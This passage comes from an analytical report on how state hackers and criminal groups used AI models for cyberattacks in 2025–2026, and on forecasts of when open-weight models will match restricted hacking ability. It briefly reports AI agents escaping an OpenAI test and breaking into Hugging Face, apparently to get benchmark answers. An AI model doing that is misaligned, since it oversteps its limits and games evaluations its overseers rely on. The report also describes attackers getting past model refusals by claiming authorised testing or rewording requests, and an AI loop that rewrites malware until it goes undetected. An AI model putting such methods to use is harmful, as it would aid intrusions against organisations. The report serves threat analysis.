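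The group relied mostly on standard open-source security tools and used little custom malware. AI seems to have saved it labour without giving it new techniques. Anthropic thought the method could spread quickly because anyone can get the same tools.

CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* recalls that outside researchers objected to the word "autonomous" because the campaign still needed significant human work. Anthropic's description of the points where humans gave approval partly supports them. The company published no internet addresses, malware samples or other traces that would let outsiders check its attribution of the campaign to China. The story advertises Claude's abilities, but it also embarrasses Anthropic, which makes outright exaggeration less likely.

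The group used an American model, so it didn't have to wait for open-weight models, which then trailed by six to ten months at hacking.

### What state hackers used AI for in 2026

Most state use that Google has reported is more modest. The table's examples come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), except for the Iranian one, which dates from late 2025 and comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

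| Group | Linked to | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| UNC2814 | China | Looking for flaws in router software, with Gemini told to act as a security expert |
| APT27 | China | Writing software to manage a network of relays that probably hides where attacks come from |
| Unnamed | China (suspected) | Scanning a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform and checking for flaws, with little human help |
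| APT45 | North Korea | Analysing known flaws and checking exploits, through thousands of repetitive requests |
| APT42 | Iran | Finding official email addresses |
| Unnamed | Russia (suspected) | Writing harmless filler code to disguise malware sent to Ukrainian organisations |

Some of this is clumsy. For example, one piece of the Russian-linked malware checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently just to look like an ordinary program. CyberScoop's coverage of Google's February findings describes Gemini as one of many tools that state groups use. One North Korean group asked Gemini for technical help several days a week, often when its hackers got stuck during an operation.

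Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to build a system for checking whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, AI agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it. An attacker normally needs days to respond to a new detection rule, and this loop removes much of that work. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

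The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages carrying malware. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in a July report, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part of its account.

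Chinese groups have also used domestic models. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and some malware development, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group was using, but said DeepSeek's models were popular because they perform well and are easy to customise.

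The doubling is weak evidence of AI's effect, because these groups may have grown or received new orders at the same time. A count of attacks also doesn't show how many succeeded. In September, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) said that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but that cyberattacks had not yet risen to match.

In June 2026, the security firm Hunt.io discovered a hacking campaign that used American and Chinese models together. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes 13 servers in Hong Kong holding victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. The attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek's V4-Pro to find ways around defences, adapt exploits and write phishing pages. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and login details from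 an Afghan one. V4-Pro was useful to skilled operators even though it had been public for only about two months and AISI had found it more than seven months behind on The Last Ones.

The most automated case was an attack on Taiwan's government in July. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings of Dream, an Israeli security firm. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised security test, much as GTG-1002 had done with Claude. Between steps, the system searched published research and databases of known flaws for techniques that suited its targets. Dream stressed that the attackers must have tuned the system carefully, so this attack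 also depended on human skill.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the incident, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). The link to the Chinese state is an inference. OODA Loop's *China Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* notes that Dream named no group and that the main clue was the attackers' use of simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Dream also could not identify the model, although the two agent frameworks the attackers used to run it were open source.

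All the hacking Anthropic found in the period it covered involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic can report only what it detects, and the most careful services are the least likely to be caught. But on the public record, states have got results from models well below the frontier.

### China's flaw-reporting rule

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that make network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also bar researchers from sharing unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. Fixing a flaw usually takes longer than two days, so officials often learn of it while every user is still exposed. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy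 (IAPS), describes how new flaws reach the Chinese state, which either reports them to the developers or keeps them for attacks.

AI could make this pipeline more valuable. If Chinese companies use models to search their own products, they will find more flaws and have to report them. A service that receives a report could use a model to build an exploit before the fix is ready. GLM-5.3's results suggest that Chinese models can now do some of this work.

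The reports could also help a model find more flaws. Google saw hackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code based on more than 85,000 cases of software flaws. WooYun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws, had collected the cases between 2010 and 2016. Reading them helps a model notice errors in a program's logic that it might otherwise miss. The government's collection would be newer and would include unfixed flaws.

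There is good evidence that Chinese-speaking hackers already search for flaws in bulk. Anthropic describes a group, GTG-10007, that used Claude to take apart network device software, guess where the flaws were, write exploits and test them on its own copies. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab.

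It isn't clear that the group worked for the state. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan province, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group collected foreign military documents that an intelligence service would want, but Anthropic says the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence operation. There is no public evidence that the flaws the group found reached the government, or that the government has combined reported flaws with a model. Both are plausible, since the reporting rule and the models already exist.

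A larger stockpile of flaws would not necessarily be more useful. IAPS points out that if many actors can find the same flaw, it loses some of its strategic value, because somebody else may report it first.

### Whether computing power will separate strong states from weak ones

IAPS expects computing power to give some states a lasting advantage even if capable models spread widely. A state with enough chips could train specialised systems and run them on demand against the exact software a target uses, instead of depending on a fixed stock of flaws. More computing power also makes an existing model better at long attacks. IAPS cites AISI's finding that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

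Running a hundred compressed copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 2,400 H100 chips, which would cost about $63 million a year to rent. A major intelligence service could afford that, but many smaller ones could not. The November limit on renting American chips abroad is about 760 H100s, enough for a Chinese company to run around 30 copies in one data centre, though the Chinese government also has chips at home.

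Training a specialised system also takes suitable data. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on the critical infrastructure of neighbouring countries. A model trained on recordings of these rehearsals could learn which attack routes work. The documents suggest that the platform's builders may have intended this, but not that they have trained a successful model.

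The argument is weaker for ordinary intrusions. At about $42 per successful simulated attack, even a poor state can afford to try many badly defended targets. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* argued in March 2026 that attackers can now grow by adding computing power instead of staff. That narrows the gap between a small service with few trained hackers and a large one.

Good software can also partly replace computing power. In research that IAPS cites, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed simulated network attacks when researchers put it inside a system designed for the purpose, and it did better than larger models without such a system. A state that misuses a foreign AI service doesn't need its own chips either. Google found one Chinese group using software that pools accounts at several American AI companies, and another trying a script that registers premium accounts and immediately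 cancels them.

Computing power will probably matter most for finding new flaws in well-defended systems, where the search is long and most attempts fail. For attacks on weak networks, a few competent people seem more important.

### Whether private models make attackers harder to identify

Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Chinese models make attacks harder to trace because their developers don't report criminal misuse. If GTG-1002 had used DeepSeek's own service, the company would have had records of the activity but probably wouldn't have published them, and if the group had run a private copy of the model, DeepSeek would have had no records.

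Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of state involvement, because few others had the staff for one. Anthropic says this sign is no longer reliable, because individuals using AI now run campaigns alone that recently needed a team. Stolen accounts also make attackers harder to identify, because the activity appears to come from the accounts' legitimate owners.

But investigators have other evidence. Google's November report on an automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave easily noticed traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google doesn't appear to have tied those hackers to a government. Dream learned about the Taiwan attack from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, and Hunt.io found its campaign's logs on the attackers' own servers.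 An AI system that runs for days needs records of what it has tried, and those records can leak. However, these are the cases in which the attackers were careless, so they may make such attacks look easier to investigate than they usually are.

American investigators have also identified Chinese state hackers without any help from an AI company. In August the Justice Department seized the domains of a scanning platform and a relay network built by QTFY, a contractor group. Lee reports that the group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and the People's Liberation Army. The group had been active since 2018, so this kind of attribution can be very slow.

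Even requests sent to Chinese AI services are not always private. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' requests on to Claude, including surveillance footage of a tracked person from a user who probably belonged to the People's Liberation Army. This is rare public evidence of Chinese military use of AI, though for surveillance rather than hacking.

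Private models therefore seem likely to remove one good source of evidence, but attribution would still be possible. They make it particularly hard to tell which model an attacker used, and testing whether a Chinese release led to an attack requires knowing that.

### The Chinese government's view

Beijing routinely denies that it conducts cyberattacks, and its officials present American models as the danger. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as cyber threats in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen described them as a turning point in finding security flaws and developing malware that posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He gave no example of an attack and did not accuse anyone of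 using either model against China.

Chen's article is also a political document. It lists six risks from AI, and the first is the threat to China's political system from rumours and hostile content. Chen criticises American export controls and closed models, and calls AI an "international public good". The article doesn't discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

The concern about capability is still reasonable, given how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed in British tests. Any American attacks that used such models would probably not appear in the public record, because most of it comes from American companies and security firms in countries friendly to the United States.

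## Use by criminal groups and other non-state attackers

Criminals have no AI laboratory and cannot legally compel one to help them, so they have to use what they can download, rent or steal. A closed service should be able to stop criminals more easily than it can stop an intelligence service, which can replace banned accounts and pay people to get round the filters. The service's records could also lead the police to a criminal, while a spy has little to fear from the police at home. Running a private copy of an open-weight model avoids the service's bans, filters and records, so open weights ought to matter more to criminals than to states.

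The best-documented criminals of 2025 and 2026 mostly used closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Security researchers at OALABS investigated him and found that he often gave Claude only vague instructions and let it work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, insisted he had permission, and got his answer. Uren points out that professional security testers send the same requests, so a service can't tell them from criminals without knowing the customer's intent.

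The evidence is lopsided, though, because developers can't see what criminals do with private copies of their models. De Gregorio notes that Xanthorox, a hacking model designed to run on private machines, was already on criminal forums in early 2025. According to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), members of the ransomware group The Gentlemen discussed using Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi for coding in leaked chats, and one recommended an altered version of Qwen 3.5 that refuses no requests. That model has 35 billion parameters and, unlike Kimi K3.1 Pro, fits on one high-end gaming graphics card when compressed. The uncensored models that a gang can easily run are still far smaller than the model that matched Mythos 5.

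Safeguards seem to work better on the strongest models, since none of the hacking that Anthropic found involved Fable or Mythos. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, but none worked. Criminals don't need open weights for ordinary hacking, because weaker closed models already help them. Open weights matter most for the abilities that closed services have so far kept from criminals.

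### What a criminal needs besides a model

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The Gentlemen group offers it as a service. An administrator supplies the software and takes 10% of each ransom, and the partners who break in keep the rest. The group's chats from November 2025 to April 2026 show that much of the business has little to do with hacking skill.

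Attackers first have to pick a victim worth attacking. One group member explained that a utility with $20 million in revenue can be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million, because an outage puts more pressure on the utility to pay. AI makes companies easier to research. It also reduces the labour each attack takes, which makes smaller victims worth attacking. But Anthropic found that people still chose the targets.

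Criminals can often buy access to a company's network. Flare's *The Age of Autonomous Attacks is Here* (2026) says they can get hundreds of thousands of working logins to company networks, but few people have the skill to make money from one. AI has made logins easier to find and to use. One French-speaking Claude user downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access keys that developers had left in the code. In another case that Anthropic describes, attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

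The gang also needs servers, ransomware and a site for publishing stolen data. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that the group's administrator built its control panel in three days with AI, but warned that the user still has to understand and correct the code. The AI can be free, because criminals steal access keys from paying customers, who are then charged for the AI used in the attacks.

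AI has done least to help with collecting the money. In one negotiation, The Gentlemen asked for $250,000 and got $190,000. To turn bitcoin into cash, they used chains of exchanges, a buyer who paid out through a Russian bank's QR codes, and a man who delivered banknotes at the end of the month. Victims also have little reason to pay if they hear that paying may not bring their files back. *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) describes one such case, JadePuffer, an attack run by a language model, which lost the data it had encrypted.

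Finally, someone has to be willing to risk prison, and AI doesn't make an attacker careful. The Ethiopian hacker edited his CV on the server he was attacking from, which gave investigators his full name and LinkedIn profile. But a lone attacker has fewer accomplices who might leak the chats.

Political attackers need less than criminals do, because they don't have to get paid. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacker used Claude against 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacker then published a tool for searching by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

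### What AI did in the documented attacks

Claims about "AI-powered" crime often cover very different uses of AI. In the CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, "linked" could describe a gang that used a chatbot to polish an email or one whose AI agent ran the whole break-in. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* separates attacks in which a model writes the malware, helps people build their tools, or runs the intrusion. Only the last kind resembles what AISI tests on its ranges.

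Baciu, of the security firm Bitdefender, investigated a ransomware attack on British schools in which AI seems to have run part of the intrusion. The main evidence is the timing of the commands. When one failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally take longer over a rewrite. The gaps between tasks lasted minutes, as if a person were reading the results and deciding what to do next. Baciu could not identify the model or rule out that someone was copying text between a chatbot and the network.

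In October, SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) described a more complete system, run by partners of those two ransomware groups. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that AI models carried out the attacks, while a person gave them instructions for each victim and reviewed every step. When a model refused, the operator presented the request as an authorised test, as the Ethiopian hacker had done. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes an earlier case, in which criminals used Claude Code against hospitals, emergency services and other organisations.

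| Attacker | AI model | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionists, 2025 | Claude | Targeted at least 17 organisations | HSToday |
| Lone hacker in Ethiopia | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Hacked at least 14 companies | Uren |
| Suspected partners of the ShinyHunters gang | Claude | Stole data on about 200 organisations through one software provider | Anthropic |
| Political hacker, spring 2026 | Claude | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |
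| Criminals planning a mass attack, May 2026 | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Built a zero-day exploit but may never have used it | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Partners of INC and The Gentlemen, October 2026 | Commercial models, through the service OpenRouter | Targeted an estimated 62 organisations | The Hacker News |
| Partner of the 3AM gang, September 2026 | Unknown | Broke into British schools | Baciu |

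All these accounts come from, or rely on, companies that sell AI or security, but a smaller case comes from the police. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three teenagers who had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program for breaking into accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile.

It is hard to tell whether AI has increased the total number of attacks. KELA counted 3,349 publicly claimed ransomware victims between 1 January and 13 May 2026, about 420 (14.5%) more than in the same period of 2025. The Gentlemen, who were not yet active in early 2025, claimed 328, but some of their partners may have moved from other gangs. A report quoted in Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* credits the group's growth to the generous split, a steady supply of stolen logins, a rival's leaked playbook and open-weight models without safety filters.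 The chats suggest that AI was not the most important of these. The group used it for coding and quick answers, but Check Point Research found that members had only discussed their more ambitious plans. The member who proposed using a private model to sort stolen data admitted, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible."

There is better evidence that AI lets each attacker handle more victims. According to Anthropic, a suspected ShinyHunters partner collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise described the benefits it saw in late 2025 as productivity gains.

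The quality of the attacks has changed less. The partners of INC and The Gentlemen broke in through known flaws and got much further by trying stolen passwords on other systems. In one case, a single password opened the victim's remote access, servers and backups. Their logs recorded mixed results against companies' security software. Anthropic says none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique, though the French-speaking political hacker used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress on at least four sites.

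The zero-day from May is the clearest sign of better quality. It let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. Google Threat Intelligence Group was highly confident that AI had helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code had a textbook style and included an invented severity score. But the exploit required a valid password, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them.

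AI may have helped more criminals with phishing than with anything else. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls EvilTokens and Kali365 the first verified AI crime tools to succeed on a large scale. Their makers built both kits with AI, and the kits use AI to write convincing emails. This doesn't require a model anywhere near the frontier.

### How a leaked exploit became WannaCry

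In 2017 a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and kept secret spread to other attackers within weeks of being leaked. The tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April, and on 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, but many organisations had not installed it.

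The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so it is not a clear example of a state's tool reaching ordinary criminals. But by early May criminals were already using the same exploit to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

WannaCry also shows that a technically successful attack can make little money. It collected roughly $140,000 from all its victims, less than The Gentlemen got from one company. It directed victims to the same three bitcoin addresses, so the attackers could not easily tell who had paid.

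A published model is like a leaked exploit in that nobody can recall it, and it lets people with modest skills benefit from work they could not have done themselves. But EternalBlue was a ready-made exploit for one flaw, and patched computers were safe from it. No patch removes a model's abilities, and the model can help find new flaws after software makers fix the old ones. Defenders can also use the model to find flaws.

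A model also takes more effort to use, because someone has to run it, direct it and pay for each attempt. WannaCry copied itself from machine to machine at no further cost. The four weeks in 2017 are therefore good evidence of how fast attackers pick up a ready-made tool, but weaker evidence of how soon a new model would cause similar damage. That damage could come soon if someone used the model to write a worm like WannaCry for a new flaw.

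### Why there has been no catastrophe

Capable models have been public for months, and no known criminal attack using AI has done damage on WannaCry's scale. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated.

The absence of such attacks is stronger evidence the longer criminals have had the models. Suppose that free access to a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro led to one such attack a year on average. There would still be a 92% chance of seeing none in the first month and a 61% chance of seeing none in the first six months. Moonshot published the weights only in November, so the lack of attacks since then is almost no evidence about that model. The absence is better evidence about models like Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

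Safeguards may explain part of it. The best closed models can break into real companies. In July 2026, according to Flare, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a benchmark. There is no public sign that criminals have had a model that good without its safeguards. In May, Flare thought that the weakness of open-weight models was holding back criminals' attempts at automated attacks. If that was right, attacks should increase within months of the release of much stronger open-weight models, and investigators should find those models on attackers' servers. Safeguards can't explain much about ordinary hacking, because they rarely stopped the Ethiopian hacker.

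Criminals may also be slow to use the AI models they already have. The Gentlemen were only talking about advanced uses of AI in the spring, but by October some of their partners were running attacks with AI agents. If slow adoption is the main limit, attacks with a given model should keep increasing long after its release, even without a better one. Leaked chats and seized servers could show whether this happens, because they record which model a gang used and when.

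Limits outside the model seem the most convincing explanation for ordinary crime. A gang that breaks into ten times as many companies still has to negotiate with them and launder the money. Gangs also have a business reason to avoid causing catastrophes. The gang behind the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States announced about a week later that it was closing, and the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin ransom. If these limits are decisive, break-ins should rise much faster than ransom payments. If AI has ended the shortage of people who can use stolen logins, the price of those logins should rise, because more buyers would be competing for each one.

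This explanation is less reassuring about attackers who don't want money. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers behind JadePuffer came back with a program built to destroy AI model files.

Some AI attacks have surely gone undetected. OALABS and SOCRadar learned of their cases from files on the attackers' servers, and the attack on the British schools could easily have passed for ordinary ransomware. Poor detection could explain why so few AI attacks are known, and it could conceal quiet theft. But it can't explain the absence of visible disasters, because people would notice a closed hospital or an empty fuel pipeline. Investigators could estimate how much AI use goes unnoticed by checking a random sample of past break-ins for the kind of timing that Baciu found.

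## Forecasts of when restricted capability becomes common

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, people began to guess how long others would need to build an AI model as good at hacking. Some gave a number of months, and enough time has passed to check several of their guesses.

### What the forecasters predicted

In April, Anthropic guessed that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a comparable model. By July, it expected many other companies to develop such models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The July forecast covers many companies rather than one, but it also counts models that are kept private, so outsiders may never know whether it came true.

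Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought only three companies had reached this level. Blockchain News' *Mythos Cyber Capabilities* reports his view that Chinese models, possibly open-weight ones, could match it within nine months. That period, counted from the April announcement, ends in early January 2027. A claim that they "could" is hard to disprove, so it seems fairest to read this as a prediction that they would.

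A project called Citizen Hacker extrapolates from benchmark scores. It counts the days between the first closed model to reach a given score on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, and the first open-weight model to match it. Across seven scores from 49% to 94%, the trend line for this gap falls from 440 days to 106 in about two years. The 106-day figure is probably too low because it leaves out scores that open-weight models have not yet matched. The project also forecasts when models without restricted access will equal Mythos Preview on three other tests, including CyberGym, where the target is 83.1%. Its main method fits the trend for each test to only five or six models.

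Booz Allen made the broadest forecast. According to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), it predicted that most of the other 17 American and Chinese models it had tested would reach Mythos's level within six months. The article appeared on 4 September, so the six months end in about March 2027.

It isn't clear what would make Booz Allen's forecast come true. A model doesn't improve by itself after release, so either the developers have to replace these models with better ones or someone has to add better software around them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the real risk comes from the whole system of model, tools and controlling software. If such systems count, the forecast had started to come true by the time it was published, because Booz Allen had got results close to Mythos's by adding software to the much weaker Claude Sonnet 5.

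### How the forecasts have done

AISI's December tests showed that an open-weight Chinese model could match Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. AISI did not test exploit development, so the best evidence on that is still GLM-5.3's ExploitBench result from August, which came close to Mythos Preview's. The table scores each forecast separately on network attacks and exploit development. For Citizen Hacker, it adds the 106 days to the date Mythos Preview was announced.

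| Forecast | Due | Simulated networks | Building exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: one other company in 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | Too slow: GPT-5.5 took less than a month | Too slow: GPT-5.6 took three months |
| Anthropic, by July: many companies in 6 to 12 months | April 2027 or later, depending on the starting date | Open: OpenAI and Moonshot so far | Open: OpenAI and probably Z.ai so far |
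| Mollick: Chinese models within 9 months | January 2027 | Right: Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Probably right: GLM-5.3, August |
| Citizen Hacker: 106 days | 22 July 2026 | Too fast by three months | Too fast by a few weeks |
| Booz Allen: most of 17 models in 6 months | About March 2027 | Open | Open |

Anthropic's April guess is the most clearly wrong of these forecasts. A competitor matched both abilities sooner than Anthropic predicted, though the error was smaller for exploits. SC Media reports that GPT-5.6 passed Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score in July. The guess covered any competitor, and Anthropic's closest competitor was an American company with similar resources.

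The 106-day forecast gave a date of 22 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at both abilities. In August, GLM-5.3 passed the 83.1% target on CyberGym, one of Citizen Hacker's own tests.

A comparison based on finding flaws might have suggested even earlier that the gap had closed. The security firm Semgrep tested models on a common kind of flaw in which a website fails to check whether users may see what they ask for. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, while Claude Code's best result, with Opus 4.6, was 37%. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one dataset and one kind of flaw. The company had access to Mythos, and its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos stood apart because it produced working exploits. He said, the month before GLM-5.3 came out, that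 "nothing open-weight is close to that".

A test that accepted a company's own claim would have been even looser. By July, the founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology was already calling its system Tulongfeng "China's version of Mythos".

Whether a forecast was right about exploit building also depends on which Mythos model the forecaster meant. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but was far behind Mythos 5. If "Mythos-class" means Mythos 5, the June model, no Chinese model is publicly known to have matched it at exploit building, and Mollick's nine months could still end before one does.

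It is uncertain whether GLM-5.3 even matches Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. If that gap is counted from GLM-5.3's August release, the model was at the level of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. The index may be a fairer guide than ExploitBench alone because it draws on many tests of exploit building. Mollick's forecast is therefore right for simulated networks but only probably right for exploits.

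Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, told SC Media that "what's frontier this month is open-weight in a few weeks". None of the independent hacking comparisons supports a lag that short.

### From a lag to an arrival date

The simplest projection takes the date when a closed model first reached a level and adds the usual lag:

arrival date = date the level was first reached + lag

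This approach doesn't require a forecast of how fast AI will improve, which is a big advantage because such forecasts change quickly. For example, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks AI can complete fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months. Over a year, the slower pace multiplies task length by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were the start of a still faster trend.

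The projection has passed one modest test. In July, before either GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months. Counting from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April, that gives a range of 7 August to 7 November 2026. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were online by 5 November, just inside the range. This test counts GLM-5.3 as matching Mythos Preview at building exploits, which Barry's comparison puts in doubt.

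The next projection is for the level of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra solved Zero Energy, the range that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could solve. The table shows when an open-weight model would match Astra under different lags.

| Lag used | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's July estimate | 4 to 7 | 3 January to 3 April 2027 |
| Lyptus Research's estimate | 5.7 | Late February 2027 |
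| Barry's comparison for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | 3 March to 3 April 2027 |
| Longest Chinese lag in general ability since 2023 | 14 | Early November 2027 |

CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) appeared on 2 December, and a forecast that starts from that date would put the open-weight version's arrival three months too late.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, expects much the same. Martin quotes its assessment that the capabilities of today's most advanced closed models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". In British intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75%, which leaves a 25 to 45% chance that this won't happen in 2027.

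The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the NCSC would be right with any lag from four to almost sixteen months after GPT-6 Astra's release. Its "today" is also imprecise, but this makes little difference. Even if "today" includes GPT-6.2 Astra and the lag is counted from as late as December 2026, a lag of four to seven months would end by July 2027.

Outsiders also cannot check how the NCSC reached its view. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, says its assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. The classified intelligence might cover unreleased Chinese models, which would make the judgement more valuable than a calculation from public dates.

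An earlier NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would give more states and other groups access to AI-enabled intrusion. The criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 already bear this out, but most involved ordinary closed models, so the prediction could come true without anyone matching the frontier.

### What could make the date wrong

The projection assumes that the next level will take as long to match as earlier ones did, so it uses what *How far behind are open models* calls a backward-looking gap as a forecast. This is reasonable when progress comes in small steps, but GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy looked like a sudden jump. Chinese developers might need much longer than seven months to match it if it took a new training method that OpenAI has kept secret, or less if a moderate improvement was enough to get past a single obstacle.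 They did repeat the spring jump on simulated networks within months, but that is one case.

Better software around a model could bring the date forward. In Semgrep's test, GPT-5.5 scored 61% and Opus 4.8 scored 53% when software listed the parts of a website worth checking and pointed the model at them. No bare model or standard coding tool in Semgrep's results came near those scores. An attacker with good software like this might match GPT-6 Astra's results with an open-weight model that fails AISI's test when using standard tools.

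A change in release policy could delay the date or keep it from arriving. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it promised to release the weights by 4 November, and it did. Maier pointed out that until the release, "open-weight" described only an intention. The next developer to reach the frontier might keep its weights closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, or wait for a licence under China's proposed export controls. The projection would then still hold for the Chinese government, but not for anyone who relies on downloading the weights.

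Faster progress at the leading companies does not change a capability level they have already reached, but it can mean that followers take longer than the usual lag to reach that level. GPT-6 Astra came out about 12 weeks after Mythos 5. If American models improved at the same pace as Chinese ones in those weeks, Moonshot would need another 12 weeks from late October to make the same progress, and would reach Astra's level in mid-January 2027. If American models improved twice as fast, Moonshot would need 24 or 25 weeks and reach that level in mid-April, a lag of a little over seven months. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which gives some support to the later date, but the estimate covers a different company and the Chinese pace may have risen too.

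Attackers also need time to start using a model after its release, though skilled ones may not need long. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was used against the Thai government within about two months of its release. With a similar delay, the first attacks using an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would come between March and June 2027. Investigators might not recognise them until later, and less skilled groups would probably take longer to adopt the model.

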